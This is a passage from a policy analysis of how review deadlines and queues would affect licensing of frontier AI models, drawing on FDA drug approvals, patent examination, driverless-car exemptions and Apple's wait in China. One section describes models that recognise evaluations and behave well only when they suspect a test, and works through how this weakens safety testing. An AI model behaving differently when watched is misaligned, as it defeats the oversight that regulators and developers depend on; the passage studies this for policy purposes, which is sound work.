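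Another group examined every new treatment that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. The features they tested included approval near a deadline and total review time, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. They found more safety problems after near-deadline approvals and fewer after very quick reviews. The second result looks like the invented example above, where easy files finished early. It is also a reason not to attribute the first result to haste alone.

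### The December rush

Drug regulators also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 American approvals and 4,871 from Europe and Asia, going back to 1980. Nearly 19% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia. None of these dates is a legal deadline. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a formal quota would have produced a surge then.

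Drugs approved in the December surge had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The difference is statistically significant in the European data but narrowly misses the usual threshold in the American data.

This study does more than the others to separate haste from difficulty. Drugs approved in December had not spent longer under review, as would be expected if regulators saved hard cases for that month. Nor were they more novel chemically or in how they act on the body. Companies might also have timed risky applications to fall due in a busy month, so Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American application should have come up for decision. Drugs due in December were no more dangerous than the rest, and the extra problems appeared only among drugs actually approved that month. In years when an unusually large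 share of approvals fell in December, that month's drugs had an even worse record.

The authors use the 20% increase in adverse reports to estimate deaths. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has 1,200 adverse reports. A fifth of 77 × 1,200 is roughly 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as many as 9,000. These totals are less reliable than the 20% figure because a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the death.

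An AI regulator would probably also see a surge of approvals at the end of the year, whatever its statute said about deadlines. The authors suggest limiting how many approvals an agency can issue in one month, or holding last-minute approvals for a second review in January.

They also argue that hurried officials approve applications because an approval is visible at once and counts as output, while the harm may take years to appear. A refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients. Frontier AI developers are equally vocal, and so far AI has no patient register or list of withdrawn products that could later embarrass the regulator.

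### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence that lack of time itself changes decisions comes from patent examination, where nobody's safety is at stake. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), followed individual examiners at the US Patent Office through more than a million applications between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15%, on the theory that senior staff work faster.

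Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't receive easier or harder files. Some promotions also raise an examiner's pay without reducing the time allowed, which helps separate the effect of time from the effect of rank. The researchers compare each examiner with the same person earlier in their career, so they don't confuse hurried examiners with naturally generous ones.

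As patent examiners rise from the lowest grade studied to the highest, the time they are allowed for each application falls by about half. Their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, a relative increase of 15 to 28%. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the objections that take longest to prepare. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since the European and Japanese offices, which devote more resources to each application, were less likely to grant patents on the same inventions.

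Time pressure led examiners to grant more applications rather than make random mistakes in both directions. American law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who hasn't found a reason to refuse must approve it. This may be the most useful result in this literature for AI licensing. Less time should mean more approvals under a statute that lets the regulator refuse a model only after finding it dangerous, but more refusals or missed deadlines under one that requires a positive finding of safety, as the chemicals law has since 2016. S. 5616 leaned toward the first kind, because a developer could apparently deploy unless the Under Secretary issued a prohibition.

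Even then, rushing doesn't always lead to a bad final decision. *Procrastination in the Workplace*, a study of patent examiners who began working from home, found that hurried reviews mainly led to more rounds of correction. The delay accounted for nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the office's backlog. A patent examiner can fix a poor first letter in the second one, but a drug regulator that has already issued a licence, or an AI regulator that has cleared open weights, has no such chance to correct a mistake.

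### Studies that found no harm from speed

The evidence on the safety of faster FDA review in general is more comforting than the evidence on whether the agency rushes decisions near the deadline. *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no association between review time and serious adverse events after allowing for each drug's novelty and other features. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs from before and after the 1992 fee law. However, AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* describes a study that did find a link between faster review and adverse reactions.

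Both sets of results could be true. The 1992 law introduced deadlines and money at the same time, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. With more reviewers, an agency can finish a file sooner without reviewing it less carefully. If the new staff improved the average review while the deadline made last-minute reviews worse, a simple before-and-after comparison might show no change.

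A 2011 Patent Office reform also suggests that how incentives are structured matters. The office kept its two-week quotas but began rewarding examiners for clearing pending work day by day. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) found that last-minute pile-ups almost disappeared and waiting times dropped sharply, with no loss of accuracy.

Slow review also harms people, though they are harder to count. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster approval under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They set the harm at about 56,000 years, which they called an extreme upper bound. This bound assumes that the law caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. On these estimates, the gains were at least three times the losses.

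The bound is less extreme than it sounds, because it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with bad labels, which is the harm that worries Carpenter and colleagues. It also depends heavily on a disputable estimate for Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market after researchers linked it to heart attacks. Still, regulators who counted only the dangers they prevented would get drug policy badly wrong.

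The gains from speed also vary widely. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, drugs in priority review gave the typical patient an extra 0.175 years of healthy life, or about 64 days, compared with 0.007 years, or under three days, for standard drugs. The FDA picks promising drugs for priority review, so the gap reflects the choice of drugs, not the faster review. But it implies that hurrying makes sense for some products and hardly matters for others. No one has a similar estimate for AI models. Delaying a model that only slightly improves on one already available would presumably matter little to users, however much it cost the developer.

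### How far the findings carry to AI

Carpenter himself doubts that drug licensing transfers easily. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Ezell consider approval regulation, in which a product needs a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They think a simple copy would fit frontier models badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and the risks may spread beyond the people who chose to use the model.

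Each of these difficulties affects how much time a review needs. A product that is hard to define delays the start of testing.

The uncertainty about harms is worse, because it leaves reviewers without a clear point at which to stop. A drug trial ends once a planned number of patients have taken the drug for a planned time, and both sides know beforehand which result would count as success. AI testers have few agreed thresholds like these. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained after the 2026 holds that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Without a threshold, a regulator can test for 30 days or 300 and still have no principled reason to stop. A longer deadline doesn't solve this problem, but publishing a standard might.

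If a model's risks spread to people who never used it, approving it by mistake does more harm than mistakenly approving most drugs would. That is a reason to give reviewers more time, but only if they use it to look for such risks.

The biggest difference, though, is when the evidence is produced. Human trials of a drug typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, all before the FDA's clock starts, so a hurried reviewer has the full evidence but reads it less carefully. Much of the independent evidence on an AI model would have to be produced during the review itself, so hurrying would reduce the amount of evidence. The studies above measure the loss from rushing the last few weeks of a decade-long process. A larger loss from rushing the experiments themselves would not be surprising, but nobody has measured it.

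Some differences between AI and drugs favour AI. Testers can run thousands of automated trials at once, which no drug company can do with patients. The developer of a hosted model can also change its safeguards overnight if a problem emerges after release.

Directly measuring how deadlines affect the quality of AI review would take many years. If the United States reviewed 20 frontier models a year, it would need about 17 years to match the 337 drugs in the 2012 study, and even that sample gave a wide interval, from 1.5 to 32. Officials setting an AI deadline will therefore have to reason from other fields and from what testing involves.

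### How long it takes to test a model

Little public information exists about how long models are tested, and most of it comes from journalists and developers. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so by that account a 30-day review would have missed them.

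The safety work on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 took weeks, which is still short by the standards of other licensed products. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many days outside evaluators had with the final version of its model. Long testing before Fable's launch didn't prevent the dispute over a jailbreak that led to the June export controls, so testing time alone guarantees little.

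More computers can speed up some of the work. Suppose testers want to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at a task. By a standard rule of thumb, they need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident. If each attempt takes eight hours and they can run 100 at a time, the test takes ten days. If the model can work alone for 40 hours and the danger might emerge only near the end, each attempt has to run for 40 hours and the test takes 50 days. Five times as many computers would bring it back to ten days.

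Other work goes only as fast as people can do it. Researchers have to recruit novices and let them try laboratory procedures to learn whether a model helps. They need a skilled hacker who is available for a week to judge whether the model matches one on a week-long job. People also have to read the strange results, work out whether the model or the test failed, and repeat the affected tests whenever the developer changes a safeguard.

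Models that recognise tests make review slower, because a model that behaves carefully when it suspects a test can pass without being safe. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

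In the example above, suppose the model recognises four tests in five and always behaves well in those. Only 600 of the 3,000 attempts reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, and 600 clean attempts support a limit of one failure in 200, not one in 1,000. Meeting the original standard would take 15,000 attempts, which at eight hours each would take 50 days instead of ten. The testers wouldn't know they needed the extra attempts, because they can't see which tests the model recognised. They would have to build more realistic tests or study the model's internal workings, and they couldn't predict how long either would take.

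A regulator can therefore gather less evidence in a fixed number of days as models get better at long tasks and at recognizing when they are being tested, unless its staff and computing budget grow too. A 30-day limit that seemed generous when Congress wrote it could be too short two years later.

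## When slow review amounts to a ban

Giving testers more time leaves less time to sell a model before it becomes obsolete. Critics of licensing argue that if a review lasts about as long as a model stays worth selling, the model is obsolete by the time it is licensed, so the law has in effect banned it.

If a model has a commercial life of 180 days from the day it is ready, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of that life, a 90-day review half, and a 180-day review all of it.

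In practice, a model goes out of date when customers can get something better, not on a fixed day as this arithmetic assumes. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. In July, it announced that it would remove the model from Codex, its coding tool, on 31 August for people signed in with a ChatGPT account, and told them to switch to a version of GPT-5.6. That gave them 179 days between GPT-5.4's release and its removal. If a regulator had held both models for 90 days, both would have arrived 90 days late, and GPT-5.4 would still have had about 179 days on sale. The argument that slow review is a ban therefore depends on whether newer models have to wait too.

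### How often developers replace their models

The table lists the main general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released to the public since February 2025, with the interval before each release. It leaves out cheaper tiers and models built only for coding, and OpenAI's list runs to September 2026.

| OpenAI model | Release | Days since last | Anthropic model | Release | Days since last |
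|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | – |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
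| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 |
| | | | Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 |

The average interval is 69 days for both companies. Google's interval is harder to state because it released its top model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected partners before the public.

These intervals partly reflect competition. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after its shortest gap, 29 days. A week before the release, Sam Altman had declared a "code red" and asked staff to focus on improving ChatGPT to avoid falling behind Google and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). A licensing system that slowed every company might also weaken the pressure to release so often.

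Government action has already lengthened the gap between two OpenAI releases. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* noted that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 came two months after GPT-5.5. The public waited another 13 days for GPT-5.6, which extended the gap from 64 days to 77.

With 69 days between models, a 30-day review would usually end well before the developer's next model was ready. With a 90-day review, the developer would usually have its next model ready three weeks before it got a licence for the last one. With a ten-month review, it would have four or five models waiting at once.

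A developer in that position might be tempted to withdraw its oldest application and submit its newest model instead. If each new submission restarted the review, and the review always took longer than the time between new models, a company that kept doing this would never get a licence. To get one, it would have to let an application finish review and accept launching a model it had already surpassed.

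### How far the frontier moves during a review

One way to estimate this loss roughly is with time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest horizon among new models grows by a factor of 2^(R/3.6) during a review of *R* months.

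| Review time | Growth of the frontier | Where the period comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | The executive order's limit on access |
| 62 days | 1.5 times | The average export licence in fiscal 2025 |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | S. 5616's limit on a review |
| 214 days | 3.9 times | The invented 90-day review with pauses |
| 10 months | 6.9 times | The FDA's goal for a standard new drug, after filing |

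Suppose a developer submits a model that can handle 20-hour tasks. After 30 days of review, the best new model can handle tasks of about 24 hours, and few customers would notice the difference. After ten months, the best new model can handle tasks of about 137 hours. By the same calculation, task length would have grown by a factor of 1.1 during the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June.

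The formula gives an average, but progress comes in jumps. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. The formula predicts growth of 1.6 times over that period, but the measured growth was 2.4 times. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been almost nothing or far larger than measured.

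The doubling time is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the 3.6-month figure were off by 10% in either direction, horizons would grow by a factor of about 5.8 to 8.5 in ten months, which doesn't change the argument much.

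A more serious objection is that time horizons on test tasks exaggerate progress in real work. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google.

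A constant gap, however large, would leave the growth factors unchanged, because they are ratios. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If horizons in real work doubled every seven months, for example, the frontier would grow by 1.3 times during a 90-day review and 2.7 times in ten months. At either growth rate, the frontier would move little during a 30-day review and a lot during a ten-month one. The dispute matters mainly for review periods in between, which is the range most of the bills set.

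A model's value does not double when it can handle tasks twice as long. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters loses almost nothing from a 90-day delay in getting such a model, while a company that wants agents to run a week-long software project may lose a great deal.

### Delay and throughput

Whether these losses stay constant or keep growing depends on how many models the regulator can review at once. Suppose a developer finishes models on 1 January, 1 March and 1 May, and each needs a 90-day review:

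| Model ready | Released if reviews run side by side | Released if reviews run one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 April (90 days) | 1 April (90 days) |
| 1 March | 30 May (90 days) | 30 June (121 days) |
| 1 May | 30 July (90 days) | 28 September (150 days) |

A 90-day review is hard to call a ban when reviews run side by side, because it delays every release by the same amount. No new models come out for the first 90 days after the law takes effect, and then they arrive as often as before. By METR's measure, the newest licensed model trails the newest finished one by a constant factor of 1.8.

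If a regulator reviews models one at a time and can finish only four reviews a year, a developer that produces six models a year will find that each model waits about 30 days longer than the one before. The backlog of models awaiting review keeps growing until the developer gives up on some of them. A shortage of reviewers can therefore act as a ban even when each review is fairly quick.

A queue can also become very long before the regulator reaches its limit. Take a regulator with one team that needs a month per model on average, so it can review 12 a year. Applications arrive at random, and some reviews take longer than others. In the standard queueing model for this situation, which assumes that review times vary a good deal, the average time from submission to decision, in years, is

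1 ÷ (models the team can review in a year − models submitted in a year)

With six submissions a year, the average model waits 1 ÷ (12 − 6) years, or two months, for a decision. With ten submissions, the wait is 1 ÷ (12 − 10) years, or six months, of which the team spends one month testing the model and the other five are time in the queue. With 11, the wait is a full year. Once submissions reach 12 a year, the queue grows without limit.

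A team with spare capacity can still have a five-month queue because applications arrive unevenly, and the team can't use a quiet month to review models that nobody has submitted yet. Some of the wait also comes from reviews that run long. If every review took exactly one month, the average at ten submissions would fall from six months to three and a half.

OpenAI and Anthropic together release about ten and a half of the listed models a year. If each model needed a licence, the average wait for a decision would be about eight months, during which the frontier would grow almost fivefold. This estimate excludes applications from Google, Meta and other developers. The wait could be shorter, because a regulator might approve minor updates with little review and developers would probably combine several improvements in one submission. It could also be longer if rivals hurry to match each other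 and apply at around the same time.

Staffing matters more here than a deadline would. If the team worked twice as fast, the average time with ten submissions would drop from six months to about 26 days. A court order would only change which submissions the team reviews first.

METR's experience suggests that a month per model is not a pessimistic assumption. The roughly 1,000 test runs in a time horizon evaluation should in theory take about a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. It measures only one kind of ability, while a licence review would cover many dangers as well as the safeguards. METR also skips models when it is short of capacity. In May 2026 it had no published horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released the month before. If a licensing regulator skipped a model,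 its developer couldn't sell it.

### Cars without steering wheels

Companies can wait years for permission from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Many federal safety standards for cars assume a human driver. According to NHTSA, a company needs an exemption to sell a vehicle that doesn't comply, such as one with no steering wheel, and may sell up to 2,500 a year under it. The company must show that the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards and that an exemption is in the public interest.

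General Motors petitioned NHTSA for a temporary exemption in 2018 and withdrew the petition in 2020. It petitioned again on 17 February 2022 for a driverless shuttle called the Cruise Origin. NHTSA took 154 days just to invite public comments, which it did in *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption*. GM withdrew that petition too in October 2024, after 32 months without a decision. EVMagz reported that Ford had also withdrawn its 2021 petition.

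In June 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy conceded that critics were right about a process that took years. Carscoops quotes his complaint that the red tape "makes it impossible to keep pace with the latest technologies". Opponents of AI licensing predict a very similar problem.

These vehicles also failed for reasons other than slow review. A Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in October 2023, and GM later gave up on the robotaxi business. Ford had closed Argo AI, its self-driving unit, before it withdrew its exemption request. A company that still badly wanted its exemption might have kept waiting, and a quick approval would not have prevented the accident.

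The delay also didn't stop driverless cars in general. Reuters explained that a fully self-driving vehicle needs no approval from NHTSA if it keeps the required human controls, so companies could put one on the road by leaving in a steering wheel that nobody used. The years without an answer amounted to a ban on one design, which the industry avoided by using another. AI developers would look for similar ways around a slow licence, perhaps by keeping a model's scores just below the threshold or by releasing a separate tool that adds the missing ability.

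The process became faster once officials wanted it to. NHTSA (2025) told manufacturers in a letter that it expected to decide most requests "within months rather than years". Amazon's Zoox applied that August for permission to run commercial robotaxis without manual controls. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA sought public comments on 10 March 2026, about seven months later. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced that the agency had granted the exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, with oversight that can change as the technology does.

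Zoox could still use its vehicles in a limited way while it waited. The US Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Issues First-Ever Demonstration Exemption to American-Built Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that on 6 August 2025 the regulator gave Zoox a separate exemption for demonstrations. A limited permission like this reduces the harm caused by waiting and gives officials evidence from real use before they make the larger decision.

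### Apple's wait in China

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Apple's experience there is closer than the driverless car cases to the prediction that slow review makes a product obsolete.

Apple released Apple Intelligence, its AI features, in the United States in autumn 2024. That November a senior Chinese official warned that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" with their own models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The official said approval would be simple for a device maker that used an already approved Chinese model. Apple talked to several Chinese companies and eventually chose Alibaba's Qwen.

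The regulator approved Apple Intelligence on 15 July 2026. In March, the features had appeared briefly on iPhones in China, apparently by mistake. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* quotes a Shanghai lawyer who thought this exposed Apple to penalties.

The Express Tribune's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026) reports that a developer trial began on 4 November, with a public launch due in December. Chinese customers will then get features that Americans have had since 2024. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Plans December Launch for Apple Intelligence in China [Report]*, lists the AI version of Siri and the image generator among the features Apple is leaving out. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally gets a release window for its debut in China* (2026) also describes the release as the 2024 set of features.

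Review took up only part of that time. OpenAI's and Google's models are unavailable in China, so Apple had to find a partner, and it also needed to process data in local data centres. About five months of the wait came after approval. The date Apple submitted a complete application isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate how long the regulator took.

The same registration system has not stopped Chinese AI development. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all work under it, and their open models are close behind the leading American models. But domestic phone makers also had to wait for the July decision. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the regulator approved seven services together, including those of Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, in its first approvals of models made for smartphones.

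The official's advice in 2024 suggests that the delay was partly deliberate policy. Slow licensing let China steer a foreign company towards a local supplier without formally banning its product. An American regulator could use delay in the same way against a foreign developer, or a domestic one that had annoyed the White House.

### Who is worse off when everyone waits

If every American developer waits 90 days, the company that finishes a model first still releases first, by the same margin. Its revenue from the model comes later, which hurts if it borrowed heavily to train the model, but rivals don't take its customers in the meantime.

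This holds only if the waits are equal. A model with unusual capabilities will probably take longer to test than one that resembles models already on sale. Suppose the leader is two months ahead, and testers need five months for its model and two for the follower's. The follower then reaches the market a month earlier, and the company that did the most to advance the technology loses its lead. That may be justified on safety grounds, but it would give developers a reason to avoid making their models look unusual.

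A developer also loses less by waiting if it can keep using the model internally. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), AI is already speeding up research on new AI at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative.

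A developer could therefore use a model to build its successor while the public waits for permission to use it. That weakens the complaint that slow licensing stops progress, but it also means outsiders would see only models that their makers had already surpassed. The longer the review, the less outsiders would know about the companies' newest models.

The August framework may not leave developers that freedom. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the reported limits on employee access during the 30 days seem to restrict a company's own staff from using its model. If so, the developer loses research time as well as sales, and each day of review does it considerably more harm.

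Some people would see slowing frontier development as a benefit of licensing. Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one is meant to slow development, and the Sanders and Casar bill would stop it for a time. Still, a slow queue is a poor way to get a pause. It delays the release of models more than their development, and its length depends on staffing, so it can end whenever Congress funds more testers. Legislators who want a slower pace would do better to vote for one openly.

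### Competitors outside the licence system

The argument is strongest when some competitors don't have to wait. A licensed model is obsolete when it is released if customers can already get a better one that never needed a licence. The most likely source of such a model is a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

A review becomes a ban in practice at about the point where it uses up an American model's whole lead over the best open model. Suppose that lead is six months. An American model that spends 90 days in review still reaches customers three months ahead. One that spends six months in review arrives with no lead, and one that spends ten months arrives four months behind a free alternative. If the lead were two months, even a 90-day review would be too long.

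Congress could extend the licence to foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, as China does with Apple. Licensing would work much less well for weights that anyone can download. The August framework doesn't try to license those weights, and Nolan notes that this leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A regulator might reasonably shorten its review of a closed model that is only slightly better than an open one, since delaying it would keep very little from an attacker.

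Small American developers complain instead that a start-up with one product has no income until the licence arrives, while a company like OpenAI can support itself by selling its older models during a review. If the start-up spends a hypothetical $3 million a month, a 90-day wait costs it about $9 million, which it may not have. Other costs don't depend on the length of the wait. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to prepare for classified testing, which may mean getting security clearances for staff.

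Most small firms don't train frontier models, so a high threshold would exempt them. But they need to know what the threshold is, and the present one is classified. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework and that firms working with open weights don't know whether they can submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Exclusion from the review could be worse for these companies than a delay.

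The people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids from hackers have the best claim to early access. Every week of review delays their use of a better model to find flaws, even if attackers are already using capable open models. It may still be right to withhold the model from the public, because it would help attackers too.

The usual answer is to give vetted defenders access before everyone else. OpenAI already does something similar. On 7 August it introduced two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). The lower level covers most defensive work with general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

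Under the executive order, defenders chosen as trusted partners still have to wait until the government's 30-day access period ends. Officials could give a few of them supervised access during that period, much as Zoox ran demonstrations while its main application was pending. The testers would also learn how the model performs on real systems.

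## Deadlines that do not end in automatic release

Congress can reduce the number of reviews, press officials to finish them, or choose a milder consequence for a missed deadline than automatic release. Any of these could keep a developer from waiting indefinitely without releasing the model by default.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software also face repeat reviews, because they keep improving their products. The FDA can now approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, the maker then needs no new application for a change consistent with the plan, as long as the device is safe and effective without the change.

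Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. A change that isn't in the plan or fails the plan's tests needs a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and the developers kept the test patients' data separate from the training data. They also checked that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

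Most AI devices still don't have a plan for future changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). If the maker can't fix problems with its plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, according to RAPS (2024), so a dispute over future updates need not delay the product.

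A plan for a frontier model could cover stronger filters, extra languages or a cheaper version. Each update would have to score no higher than the licensed model on tests of dangerous capabilities and resist attacks on its safeguards at least as well. Opus 4.6 would probably have fallen outside such a plan, because its measured time horizon was more than double that of Opus 4.5.

The main weakness of these plans is that they cover only changes the maker can foresee when it applies. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, object that such foresight is often impossible for innovative AI and that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition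 must be.

Many small updates could also add up to a very different model. The device statute deals with a related problem by letting makers of new devices compare them only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions changed under a plan. An AI law could likewise require developers to compare every update with the version the regulator tested.

Even narrow plans could shorten the queue. In the earlier example, a team that could review 12 models a year and received 10 took six months on average to decide. If plans covered half of those submissions, the average would fall to 52 days.

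### Licensing the developer

Congress could go further and license the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that frontier AI law apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, rather than to particular models.

They think frontier AI is closer to banking than to drugs, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on how well the company protects its systems. A drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They also worry that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers will avoid looking for those properties.

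Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on licensing, but a developer licence would fit their argument. The regulator would examine a company's testing, security and internal controls, and a company that passed could release models without seeking approval for each one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a standing team of examiners, based on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, alongside government testing of models.

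The FDA's Pre-Certification pilot, described in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, was meant to speed up reviews for software developers that demonstrated "organizational excellence". The agency concluded in 2022 that a full programme would need new legislation.

A developer licence covers models that nobody outside the company has seen, and even a careful company can build one that surprises it. Standing supervision can fail too. Federal Reserve examiners had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. Officials would also hesitate to suspend a developer's licence, because that might take all of its products off the market at once.

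A spending threshold would also miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. A sensible compromise would use the company licence for ordinary releases and keep individual review for any model above a capability threshold, whoever built it.

### An extension, a named official and a refund

Suppose a law gives the regulator 60 days to decide on an application, and one 30-day extension if it publishes a list of the unfinished tests. If it still hasn't decided, the application goes to a named official, who has ten days to decide. This gives testers some flexibility without letting them extend the deadline repeatedly, and it identifies who is responsible for any further delay.

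The FDA's programme for breakthrough devices has a similar rule. Once the agency has agreed in writing to a clinical trial plan, it can depart from the plan without the company's consent only if the director of the reviewing office identifies a substantial scientific issue. The director must give the company a chance to meet before making the decision, and must put the decision in writing.

The FRONTIER Act also makes one official responsible, but the Commerce Secretary can renew a final emergency order any number of times, as long as each renewal is based on a new written finding. Export licensing has an escalation procedure that ends with the President, who has no deadline to decide. Escalation makes a missed deadline less likely, but the law still needs a default in case the last official doesn't decide either.

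A simpler remedy is to refund the fee when a decision is late. Since 2013 councils in England have generally had to refund a planning fee if they don't decide within a set time, which is 26 weeks for large projects. The refund isn't due if the applicant has agreed to an extension, and an applicant who fears a refusal has good reason to agree.

For a frontier developer, even a $2 million refund would be trivial next to the cost of the delay. It would matter more to the regulator, which would lose money it needed to pay testers. Congress could pay refunds from general funds instead, but the agency would then have less reason to avoid them.

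### A refusal, a partial release or a provisional licence

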